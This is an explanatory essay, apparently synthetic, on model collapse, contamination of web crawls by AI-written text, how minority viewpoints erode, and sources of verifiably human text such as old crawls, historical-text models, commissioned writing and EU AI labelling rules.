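Their experiment with a small language model had less bleak results. They repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own continuations of Wikipedia text. Without the original data, its perplexity on human text rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round as an anchor, performance on this measure got only slightly worse.

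Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained mathematically why keeping old data helps. They used linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each fitted model generates new answers with some random noise, and the next model learns from them. Under replacement, the noise from every round adds up:

average error after n rounds = n × error of the first model

Under accumulation, the output of round i is only one part in i of the data when it first enters the collection. Its noise therefore has a smaller effect, and because the error is squared, the effect shrinks by i²:

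average error after n rounds = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × error of the first model

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original under replacement but less than 1.64 times the original under accumulation. More data is not enough by itself, because the error keeps growing, though slowly, if the developer discards the old data and generates a collection as large as the accumulated one would have been.

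*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulating data can prevent collapse in models that meet certain mathematical conditions, but that some models collapse severely even when the developer keeps all the earlier data.

For viewpoints, a more important limit is that Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof covers only random errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), which analyzes a simple statistical language model, also assumes that models have no consistent bias. A model would break this assumption if it consistently expressed a minority view less often than its training data does.

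### Why 1 percent can count as collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds much worse. They found that even if only 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, collecting more data eventually stops improving the model. They also used linear regression, but studied a single mixture of real and synthetic data in which the synthetic answers are consistently wrong. With enough data, random noise averages out and this remains:

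remaining error ≈ (synthetic share)² × mismatch between synthetic and real data

The remaining error is 0.01 percent of the mismatch when 1 percent of the data is synthetic, and about 6 percent when the synthetic share is 25 percent. The practical effect may therefore be very small when there is little synthetic data. The result still counts as collapse because the error never reaches zero, however much data the developer adds.

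Squaring also makes the effect look smaller than it would in a count of viewpoints. In the same regression, when 25 percent of the data is synthetic, the model's answers move a quarter of the way from the real ones to the synthetic ones, but the squared error is only a sixteenth of the mismatch.

Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. If the test data were older human text, text by people whose views had since changed would count as synthetic. The same mathematics therefore applies to changes in human writing as well as to contamination by AI text, as long as the goal is to match what people used to write.

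The same study also tested whether giving synthetic data less weight would help. With plenty of real data, the best weight was close to zero, so the developer should leave the synthetic data out. Leaving it out requires knowing which texts are synthetic, and nobody knows that for a contaminated anchor.

The language experiment supports the theory only in part. The researchers trained new models on a mix of stories written by a small GPT-2 model and the stories that model had learned from. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement, but the researchers expected a plateau rather than observing one. In simpler experiments with images of handwritten digits, improvement did level off.

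### Average error and rare views

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three define it as a rise in average error, but one counts any rise, another only a catastrophic rise, and the third only a rise without limit. A fourth definition concerns how much a model gains from additional data. The other four describe changes in content: less variety overall, whole categories vanishing or blurring together, rare material disappearing, and models producing material unlike anything in the original data.

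These differences have led researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. One team found that an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

Average error is a poor guide to how well a model preserves a minority viewpoint under any of these definitions. Suppose the share of a model's texts that express a view falls from 10 to 5 percent and nothing else changes. The model's average surprise at a human text, summed over its words, would rise by about 0.02 units. A 500-token text could plausibly have a total surprise of 1,000 units, in which case halving the view's share would raise the error by only about 0.002 percent.

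The main results therefore provide quite different amounts of evidence about rare content:

| Work | Training data | Average error | Rare content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues' proofs | Old data discarded | Grows without limit in the bell-curve case | Disappears first |
| Suresh and colleagues' proofs | Old data discarded | Not the main subject | Lasts longer the more often it occurred originally |
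| Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof | Old data kept | At most about 1.64 times the first model's error | Not covered |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues' face images | Old data kept | Rises slowly | Glasses and accessories disappear |
| Dohmatob and colleagues' proofs | One mixture of real and synthetic data | Stops falling before it reaches zero | Not covered |

The face images are the most worrying result for rare content. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories, even though the original photographs stayed in the training data. Keeping rare examples in a collection therefore does not guarantee that a model will reproduce them, though a language model or a different kind of image generator might behave differently.

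Schaeffer and colleagues think the average error of models trained on web data will not rise catastrophically, because developers keep old data and collect more of it. But they expect models to lose some rare content, and say it is unclear how much or how quickly. They knew of no work linking this loss to whether developers replace old data or add to it.

Some researchers argue that complete collapse is too slow to matter. In the simple sampling case, the number of rounds before only one item remains grows in proportion to the amount of data and its variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing any sign of it. However, this calculation covers only chance losses from sampling. If each model's output replaced the previous training data and expressed a view 90 percent as often as that data did, the view would lose half its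 share in seven rounds, regardless of the collection's size.

### When the "real" data already contains model text

Some of the best-known language experiments used anchors that were entirely model-written. Gerstgrasser and colleagues began with stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Dohmatob and colleagues with stories by Mixtral. This is reasonable for testing how errors build up over repeated training. But when accumulation prevented collapse in the first experiment, it kept later models close to GPT's stories, which doesn't show how close they were to stories that people write.

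*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes an accumulation procedure that trains on all the data gathered so far, without anyone having to tell human text from model text. This is encouraging for developers with unlabeled web crawls, but the procedure assumes that the first collection was human-written. That is true of an archive from before 2022 but not of a crawl from 2026.

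*Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) comes closer to the problem of a contaminated anchor. It studies a learner whose new data contains the output of its own earlier models, and examines the limits of the standard approach of fitting all the examples as well as possible. The contamination comes from the learner itself rather than from random noise or an attacker. The paper analyzes two basic problems, estimating an average and learning a rule that sorts examples into categories, both of which are easier than learning a spread of moral opinions.

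*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers several models that learn from one another's output and from real data. It also notes that synthetic data has entered benchmark collections and human annotations. If the test text is as contaminated as the anchor, a model that has drifted toward AI text could appear to predict "human" text better than one that has not.

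*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) treats contamination like an infectious disease that spreads between text collections and models. A contaminated collection infects the models trained on it, and their output infects more collections. Filtering or retraining can cure collections and models, but they can be reinfected. Contamination kept spreading in all three scenarios Wang tried, and the ability to detect synthetic text influenced the outcome most.

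Wang describes the calibration as illustrative. The model does not include people whose views could change, so it could not have found that human drift mattered more than detection. Knowing that a collection is "infected" also does not show how much of any viewpoint it has lost.

### An illustration with one viewpoint

A simple calculation can show what contamination might do to a single viewpoint. The numbers are invented, so the results illustrate how the process works and do not forecast its size. The calculation uses five quantities:

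- h is the share of human texts that express the view.
- m is the share of the latest model's texts that express it.
- a is the share of the training data that the developer takes from the anchor. The rest is openly model-written.
- c is the share of the anchor that is really model text.
- s is how much of the view each new model preserves. If s is 0.9 and 10 percent of the training texts express the view, 9 percent of the model's texts will.

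The share of the next model's texts that express the view is then:

next m = s × [a((1 − c)h + cm) + (1 − a)m]

If an anchor makes up a share a of the training data and a fraction c of the anchor is model-written, human text makes up a(1 − c) of the training data. The rest is model text, so contamination has the same effect as shrinking the anchor. An anchor that makes up half the training data but is one-quarter model-written is equivalent to a clean anchor that makes up 37.5 percent.

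Suppose 10 percent of people's texts express the view, the first model matches them, s is 0.9 and the anchor is half the training data:

| Contaminated share of the anchor | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 25% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 9.0% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 9.0% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 0% |

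At 25 percent contamination, close to the estimated share of pages with AI text in the latest crawl, the view eventually falls to 7.7 percent, compared with 8.2 percent with a clean anchor. Most of the loss occurs even without contamination, because each model under-expresses the view. If a filter reduced contamination to 9 percent, as in the earlier example for English pages, the view would settle at about 8.0 percent.

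A developer could also make up for contamination by using more of the anchor. If a quarter of the anchor is model text, raising its share of the training data from half to two-thirds brings human text back to half of the total. This no longer works once more than half the anchor is contaminated, because even training on the anchor alone would leave the data less than half human. Xie and Hu cite a proof that stability depends on a high enough ratio of real data, and a developer who relies on the label "human" will overestimate that ratio.

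The outcome depends heavily on s:

| Share of the view each model preserves (s) | No contamination | 25% contamination | 80% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.2% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

If models reproduce the view exactly as often as it appears in their training data, which is close to the assumption in the more reassuring proofs, contamination makes no difference in the long run. If models strongly suppress the view, it becomes rare even when the anchor is entirely human-written, and contamination makes it rarer still.

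For a view that models favor, s is greater than 1 and the effect is reversed. If s is 1.1, a view found in 10 percent of human texts would settle at 12.2 percent of model texts with a clean anchor and 13.2 percent with one that is one-quarter contaminated.

The same calculation shows that accumulation greatly slows the decline caused by a consistent bias but does not stop it, because the original human batch becomes an ever smaller part of the collection. Suppose a developer starts with one batch of human text and adds an equally large batch of model text each round, with s at 0.9 and no new human text. A model trained on ten batches would express the view in 7.4 percent of its texts, and a model trained on 100 batches in 5.9 percent. Under replacement, the share would fall below 1 percent within about 22 rounds.

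### If people's views follow the models'

So far, the share of people who express the view has stayed at 10 percent. Now suppose that the human share moves one-tenth of the way toward the models' share in each round, and that the anchor contains no AI text. After ten rounds, the view appears in 8.7 percent of human texts and 7.4 percent of model texts. Both shares eventually fall to zero, although the human share takes about 45 rounds to halve.

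The outcome is different if some people are never influenced. Suppose 20 percent of writers always express the view at the original rate, and the rest gradually come to match the models. The view then settles at 4.7 percent of model texts and 5.8 percent of all human texts. If half the writers are independent, the figures are 6.9 and 8.5 percent. In the long run, only text from independent writers holds the view in place. Its share of the training data is the anchor's share, times the human fraction of the anchor, times the independent fraction of human writers.

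A clean anchor with 20 percent independent writers therefore has the same effect as an anchor that is 80 percent contaminated when people's views are stable: models express the view 4.7 percent of the time. With contamination, people still express the view 10 percent of the time, and a developer who could remove all the AI text would bring models back to 8.2 percent. That remedy isn't available with human drift, because the anchor contains no AI text and people's own writing has changed.

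Whether a moved anchor is a problem depends partly on why people's opinions changed. If a chatbot gave them better arguments and they changed their minds after thinking them over, a model that reflects their new opinions is accurate. If they only absorbed a default that every model shares, the new text records what they say just as accurately, but it no longer provides an independent check on the models.

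The illustration makes several simplifying assumptions. It treats all models as one, although Dolezal and colleagues note that it is an open question whether models degrade the same way when they learn from many different models. If those models suppressed different views, some of the losses would cancel out. The illustration also holds contamination constant, although the share of AI-written text on the web has been rising, and it assumes that contaminating text always comes from the latest model.

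The illustration's biggest simplification is to assume that only models influence people. Elections, religious movements, wars and arguments with relatives also change opinions, and some people will react against a view because chatbots keep repeating it. The illustration also ignores chance, so a view can become rare but can't disappear through bad luck. It counts positions but not the reasons people give for them.

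### Training on recent web crawls

Training models on different crawls and comparing them is one way to look for damage from contamination. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did this while building FineWeb, an open collection of English web text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the source as Common Crawl collections from 2013 to 2024. Hugging Face judged the quality of data by training small models on it and testing them on "early-signal" benchmarks, tasks that can reveal differences between datasets without a full-sized training run.

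Models trained on the last few crawls did well. A MetaFilter discussion, verylazyminer's *FineWeb*, reproduces a passage in which researchers consider whether synthetic text contributed. They counted words typical of ChatGPT as a proxy for AI text and found a steep increase in recent crawls, but cautioned that this was not enough to conclude that synthetic text was improving the data.

The result is good evidence against the idea that any noticeable amount of AI text on the web immediately ruins a model. It is much weaker evidence that AI text helps, because the web changed in other ways over the same years. Clear explanations by ChatGPT might also help a small model answer benchmark questions without making it better at representing what people think.

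FineWeb's comparison is also old. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that about 8 percent of crawled pages contained AI text in April 2024, a third of the share in August 2026. More importantly, most questions in benchmarks of this kind have one accepted answer. A model could answer them all correctly and still have lost most of the reasons people give for opposing rent control, so scores can stay steady even when value narrowing is severe.

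Training a single generation of models also can't show what happens over repeated rounds. In the illustration, a model expresses the view in 9 percent of its texts after one round whether the anchor is clean or completely contaminated, because the first model's output still matches what people write, and differences appear only in later rounds. A useful test on newer crawls would need to run at least two rounds and measure the range of viewpoints as well as benchmark scores. It should measure them before post-training, which could narrow every model's answers and hide differences in what the models learned from the crawls.

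Developers' quality filters, like AI-text detectors, could narrow an anchor by rejecting the kinds of pages where a particular opinion usually appears. Hugging Face created FineWeb-Edu by selecting pages from FineWeb for their educational value, using ratings by Meta's language model Llama 3.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back, and then learn from the results. They call it "lock-in" when one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade or disappear.

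The mathematical model has one AI adviser and many people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone makes their own noisy measurements. The AI combines the estimates people give it and reports the result, which people treat as independent evidence. But the AI's report already includes what they told it earlier, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the process repeats.

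Whether this ends badly depends on how much each side trusts the other:

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

The group becomes confident in a wrong answer above this threshold, while people's estimates converge on the truth at or below it. With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to cross it, where 1 means giving someone else's belief the same weight as one's own. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, so a chatbot with millions of users would not necessarily cross the threshold. The people in this example never talk to one another.

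The mathematical result is less relevant to values than its name suggests. Everyone in the model is estimating the same number, so they end up agreeing even when the process works well. The threshold determines whether they agree on the truth. A question such as how to weigh loyalty against honesty may have no single correct answer, and the concern there is that people will stop disagreeing.

Qiu and colleagues' simulation dealt with disputed opinions more directly. They gave 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, different starting beliefs on topics from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate community. In each round, an "authority" running on the same model summarized the copies' beliefs, and the copies then updated them. The group ended up near one extreme on all four topics. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court.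 Opinions on it began in two opposing clusters and were tightly concentrated after 200 rounds.

Real people might respond very differently. The simulated people were all copies of one model, so a shared leaning may have pushed them toward the same view. They also had no friends, newspapers or personal experience to weigh against the authority. The simulation shows that such a loop can remove disagreement among language models, but it provides little evidence about whether, or how quickly, this would happen among people.

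The researchers also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a dataset of about a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT's models, collected through a website that offered free access. They extracted concepts related to morality, politics or religion from users' messages and measured how varied they were. If new models reinforce what people already say, the variety should start falling faster when the site switches to a newer version.

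On the main measure, the trend turned downward after all three version changes that the researchers could test. Over the whole period, however, the variety of value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for who was writing, all six measures of variety fell after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. If version changes had no effect, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one on the main measure would be 7 percent.

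Changes in what people used the site for could partly explain the drops. A new version of the model might be better at some task and attract more requests for it, which would reduce the variety of messages without changing anyone's beliefs. The timing also doesn't fit a slow change in opinion well, since people are unlikely to adopt a model's values on the day a website updates it. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred, and describe their findings as early evidence.

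The measure also covers topics, not positions, so the WildChat results suggest that the topics people raise with a chatbot may become less varied, but they do not establish that values narrow.

Shumailov and colleagues expect records of real people's interactions with models to become more valuable as AI text spreads. If the lock-in hypothesis is right, those records may also be among the first human texts to change. Qiu and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis with a browser extension that alters chatbot answers for randomly chosen users. The experiment could estimate how far people's views move toward a model's, for which the illustration above uses an invented value.

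## Sources of text that can still be shown to be human

If a minority view survives only because of writers whom models have not influenced, a developer needs to know where to find those writers' text. Possible sources can be judged by how certain it is that people wrote the text, whose views it contains, and whether it keeps up with what people now think, but no source does well on all three.

### Saved copies of old pages

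People often compare text from before ChatGPT to low-background steel. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air, and after the first nuclear test in 1945, that air carried traces of radioactive fallout into the metal. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, some of it from sunken warships.

The comparison between old web crawls and steel made before nuclear testing works in one respect, since nobody can add AI text to a crawl saved in 2021. But no test can confirm who wrote a page the way an instrument can measure the radioactivity of steel. New steel is also now clean enough for most purposes, because fallout declined after most countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, while the amount of AI text on the web is still increasing. And old text goes out of date, while old steel still shields a detector as well as new steel does.

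Some dataset builders already use old crawls as a source of human-written text. The Hugging Face user G-reen describes *cc-2021-raw*, a set of English pages from a late-2021 Common Crawl collection, as a "pre-2022 human-authored text corpus". The filters G-reen describes check length, characters and language, so the claim of human authorship depends only on the date.

To show that a page's text predates widespread AI writing, it is enough to know when a crawler saved it. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), which studies how later information gets into tests of fact-checking systems, treats an archive's timestamp only as the latest possible publication date, because the page may be much older. That is a drawback for fact-checkers who need to know when a claim appeared, but it doesn't matter here, because a copy saved in 2021 cannot contain anything written later.

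The date printed on a live page is much less reliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used the date filters on Google and DuckDuckGo to find pages from before each of about 390 forecasting questions opened. A language model found later information in about a third of the pages, and in more than 46 percent of those for questions from 2021 and 2022. One page, first published in 2017, listed missile launches through 2023. Another was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

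These figures show that a developer can't build a pre-2022 collection by downloading today's web and keeping the pages with old dates. They don't measure AI text, and the searches probably favored pages about unfolding events, which their owners have more reason to update. Old forum posts exported after 2022 may also contain newer text, because members could have edited them before the export. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, time-stamped copies of the web, which old crawls provide.

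### Machine translation before 2022

Even a correctly dated crawl contains text that no person wrote. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) analyzed 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages that had translations elsewhere on the web. The sentences came from Common Crawl collections dated December 2017 to February 2020. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were, which suggests that machines produced them.

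About 57 percent of these translated sentences appeared in three or more languages. Most of the web is not translated. Only 9.4 percent of English sentences and 17.5 percent of French ones had any translation. But Thompson and colleagues conclude that in languages with little web text, machine translation made up a large fraction of everything online.

The translated text also came from an odd selection of writing. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5 percent of the sentences that appeared in two languages and 40.1 percent of those that appeared in eight or more. The researchers looked up some of the sentences in the second group and found that most came from low-quality articles on subjects like deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. Publishers had apparently written these articles in English and translated them in bulk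 to earn advertising revenue.

A person probably wrote the English originals. But a developer who collects 2019 text in a small language to learn what its speakers value will also collect a lot of advice translated from English. Thompson and colleagues suggest treating a sentence's appearance in many languages as a warning sign of machine translation. They also cite another group's report that simple rules for filtering out the output of common translation plug-ins remove most of the translated text the group had collected in such languages.

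### Models trained only on old text

Books and newspapers from before the computer age were almost certainly written by people. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Both teams mainly wanted to study history and how models generalize, but their results also show the uses and limits of purely human training data.

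Old text produces a usable but weaker model. Levine and colleagues compared talkie, which was trained on old text, with a "modern twin" that had the same design and used the same amount of computation but was trained on web text from FineWeb. Talkie did worse on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Poor scans probably explain some of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

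These collections also contain later information. Talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936, and it has information about the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues point to misdated modern documents and to introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books.

Talkie also has the values of its sources, as its developers warn. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares using it to talking with an educated gentleman of the high imperial era who is full of bad ideas. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who developed a family of models trained only on text from before a cutoff date, say in *History LLMs* that such models more reliably reproduce the moral judgments of the period, but they give no measurements to support this. *Chronologic* (2026), which presents a test of how well models can answer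 as someone from a given time and place, cautions that a model of old texts may not capture how the people who wrote them thought.

Those texts also come from a small part of society. Books from Harvard Library supplied 97.7 percent of TypewriterLM's training text, while parliamentary debates and court proceedings together supplied less than half a percent. The shortage is much worse in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, but one of the two best-known earlier collections had only about a million. By a common rule of thumb, a million words is enough to train a model about 130,000 times smaller than talkie.

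Modern models can still influence a model pretrained on old text during post-training. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and a smaller version spoke in listicles after this stage. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every example answer to use only words from a pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, and a language model ranked the answers, so a modern model influenced which old sentences counted as good.

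Luo and colleagues also mention models that other researchers built, mostly for financial forecasting, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. Giving the 2021 and 2024 versions the same moral dilemmas would be an easy first check of whether recent text expresses a narrower range of values. Changes in public opinion would also affect the result, so a difference alone would not show that AI text was the cause.

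### A question that changed after 2022

In February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under a state law on wrongful death. Several fertility clinics stopped offering in vitro fertilization (IVF), and within weeks legislators passed a law to protect the clinics.

A crawl from 2021 contains plenty of arguments about the moral status of embryos, many of them from theologians, philosophers and campaigners on abortion, but nothing from patients whose treatment stopped because of the ruling, or from opponents of abortion who then had to decide whether their principles also ruled out IVF. A model that relied only on the 2021 text could state the old arguments well and still misjudge who holds which position and why.

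When opinion has changed, old text can be a worse guide to current views than new text contaminated with AI writing. Suppose, hypothetically, that the share of people who hold some view has risen from 10 to 20 percent since 2021. The view still appears in 10 percent of the old archive. If a new collection is one-quarter AI text, and the view appears in 10 percent of the AI text and 20 percent of the human text, it appears in 17.5 percent of the whole collection. Even if the view never appeared in AI text, the new collection would be closer to current opinion than the archive as long as less than half of the new collection was AI-written. Where opinion has not changed, the old archive is the better source, so a developer has good reason to keep both.

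### Recent text from institutions and communities

Taking recent text mainly from universities and governments would reduce contamination but favor institutions over small sites and individuals, which could narrow a collection more than AI text does. Suppose a view appears in 10 percent of human-written pages on small sites, 2 percent of those on institutional sites and 5 percent of AI-written pages. Suppose also, in line with estimates by Visokay and colleagues, that 27.5 percent of small-site pages and 6 percent of institutional pages contain AI text, and that a model wrote those pages in full. The view would then appear in 8.6 percent of the small-site collection and 2.2 percent of the institutional one. A view that institutions express more often, such as a technical objection to a new regulation, would be more common in the institutional collection.

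Some institutional sites publish disagreement, in transcripts of parliaments, courts and town meetings. These transcripts are dated, name the speaker, and can include people who would never write a web page. Luo and colleagues used British parliamentary debates and records from London's Old Bailey court for variety. In recent transcripts, though, a politician may be reading a speech that an aide or a chatbot drafted.

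Moderated communities contain more ordinary argument, and on Reddit the replies seem to be almost entirely human. But if moderators enforce a ban on AI text using their own suspicions or a detector, they will sometimes remove posts by people who write like a chatbot.

A developer can reduce these distortions by first deciding how much text to take from each kind of site, then looking for the pages with the least AI text within each kind. The collection would still include small businesses and local clubs, but it would contain more AI text than a collection of university pages.

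### Paying people to write or talk

Newly commissioned text can be up to date, and the developer can choose whom to ask. The main problem is quantity. Suppose people write 500 words an hour and are paid $20 an hour. Collecting 1,000 words from each of 10,000 people would cost $400,000, not counting recruitment and supervision, and would produce about 13 million tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 450,000 times as many tokens. Commissioning 0.1 percent of that pretraining text would cost nearly $180 million.

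Commissioned text is therefore more practical for post-training, where small collections can have a large effect. Luo and colleagues kept their first set of examples to 1,000 partly so that people could review each one. Commissioned text is also useful for measurement, since a developer needs far fewer texts to check how often people express a view than to train a model.

Even then, capturing rare views requires fairly large samples. A developer must ask about 300 randomly chosen people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one who holds a view shared by 1 in 100, and must repeat this in every country of interest. The study of story morals described earlier collected 588 answers, an average of three for each story in each language. A group of three has a 73 percent chance of missing a moral that one reader in ten would draw. Three answers may be enough for comparing people with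 models overall, but they are too few to preserve the less common readings.

Face-to-face interviews can reach people who rarely write, and it is hard to consult a chatbot unnoticed during one. However, speech-recognition systems used to transcribe the recordings might tidy up or invent what someone said. Levine and colleagues found a similar problem with scanned pages, where modern AI transcription systems tended to insert modern facts into old text. Developers should therefore keep the recordings and have people check a sample of the transcripts.

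Supervisors can confirm that nobody used a chatbot during a session, but not how participants formed their opinions. People may also keep unpopular opinions to themselves when someone is watching, and those are often the opinions most needed in an anchor dataset. One compromise is to let participants write alone on a computer without internet access, and to store their names separately from their answers.

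### What a signature proves

Dolezal and colleagues doubt that governments can rely on detectors or on watermarks that people can easily remove. They suggest using cryptography to verify that content came from people, along the lines of C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed records to files.

A publisher uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the exact text, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes a single word, the check fails. A program can use the same method to sign a record of how it created or edited a file.

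Proof-of-personhood schemes aim to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. One such project, World, scans people's irises. These schemes would not stop someone from pasting in a chatbot's answer, but they would let a developer limit how much text each person contributes. The owner of the 18 websites with more than 290,000 posts would then count as one contributor.

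| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Archive's timestamp | The text existed by that date | Who or what wrote it |
| Publisher's signature | The holder of the key approved this exact text | Whether a model drafted it |
| Signed record from a writing program | Which program saved the text and which of its features the writer used | Whether the writer retyped a chatbot's answer from another screen |
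| Proof of personhood | One real person controls the account | Whether that person wrote the posts |
| Supervised session | Nobody used a chatbot in the room | Where the opinions came from |

None of these records shows who came up with the ideas, so someone who puts a chatbot's argument into their own words could pass every check in the table.

Accepting only signed text would skew the training data. Newspapers and universities can manage cryptographic keys more easily than small businesses can, and people who criticize their government or employer have good reasons to avoid anything that links their posts to their biometric data or passport.

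### Labels under European law

The European Union requires labels on some AI text rather than on human text. According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires providers of AI systems to add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate. Organizations that use AI must also tell readers that some of the text they publish was generated by AI.

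Providers whose systems were on the market before August have until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking rule. The Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* reports that text generated before August needs no label. The rules therefore don't cover the AI pages already in crawls. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

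The duty to tell readers that text is AI-generated applies only if the text informs the public on matters of public interest and nobody has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. According to Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, the Commission's final guidelines define public interest broadly, including politics, public health and scientific developments open to debate. The review must be substantial, and a publisher loses the exception if AI materially changes the text after an editor has approved it.

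The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) reports that the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way for companies to show compliance. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that the code allows media companies to rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exception.

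The labelling exception for human-reviewed AI text makes sense for readers, who mainly need to know whether someone takes responsibility for an article, but it is much less helpful for training data. A newspaper needs no label for a column that a chatbot wrote and an editor carefully checked. A product description or a page about boat maintenance probably needs no label either, because it does not concern the public interest.

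The machine-readable marks could be more useful to a developer because they apply to text on any subject. But a mark stored alongside the text is lost when someone copies only the words, and a hidden pattern in the words may not survive rewriting. Marks could also lead developers to discard human opinions. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treated text that mixes human and AI material as synthetic, although the Act exempts tools that only do standard editing.

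An AI label is good evidence that a model helped write a text, but a missing label is very weak evidence that a person wrote it alone.

### Choosing a target for diversity

A developer could also stop asking who wrote each text and instead control how often each viewpoint appears in the training data. The simplest method is to give more weight to texts that express an underrepresented view:

weight = target share / current share

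If a view appears in 4 percent of a collection and the target is 10 percent, each text that expresses it counts 2.5 times, and every other text counts about 0.94 times. This weighting works whether contamination or human drift made the view rare.

Weighting can't bring back a view that has disappeared. If only a few texts express a view, giving them more weight trains the model on the same wording repeatedly. The developer could ask a model to write more of these texts, but they might repeat only the reasons that model produces most often. Someone also has to label the viewpoint of every text, in practice with another model. As with the rent-control pages, labels that cover only positions would not show whether the reasons behind them had been lost.

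The usual objection is that someone must choose the target. In the surveys described earlier, 41 percent of Americans but 83 percent of Russians put a strong economy before a good democracy. A company trying to match public opinion would have to pick one of these figures or some average across countries, while one trying to represent both sides equally would pick 50 percent. Either company would also have to decide whether to give openly dehumanizing opinions any share. These are political decisions, and a handful of AI companies have no obvious right to make them for everyone.

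But a developer who trains on an unweighted crawl also accepts a target, which is the mix of views already on the web. That mix overrepresents English and people who like to publish. If the developer writes a target down, critics can at least dispute something specific.

Setting the target by survey would again require human data, though far less of it. Reliable answers from a few thousand people could set the share of each opinion in a training collection of trillions of tokens, and comparing those answers with polls from before late 2022 could show which opinions have changed since. The developer would then have to decide whether to update the target every year, which would reproduce any drift in human opinion, or leave it fixed at the opinions of 2022.

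Dataset builders have so far pursued variety more loosely. Levine and colleagues plan to add more languages to talkie's collection, partly to include more perspectives, but they give no target shares. Dolezal and colleagues propose that search and recommendation systems reward semantic diversity as well as verified human origin. A search engine could increase semantic diversity by covering more subjects without showing anyone a wider range of opinions, as the comparison of abortion and dog-grooming pages showed.
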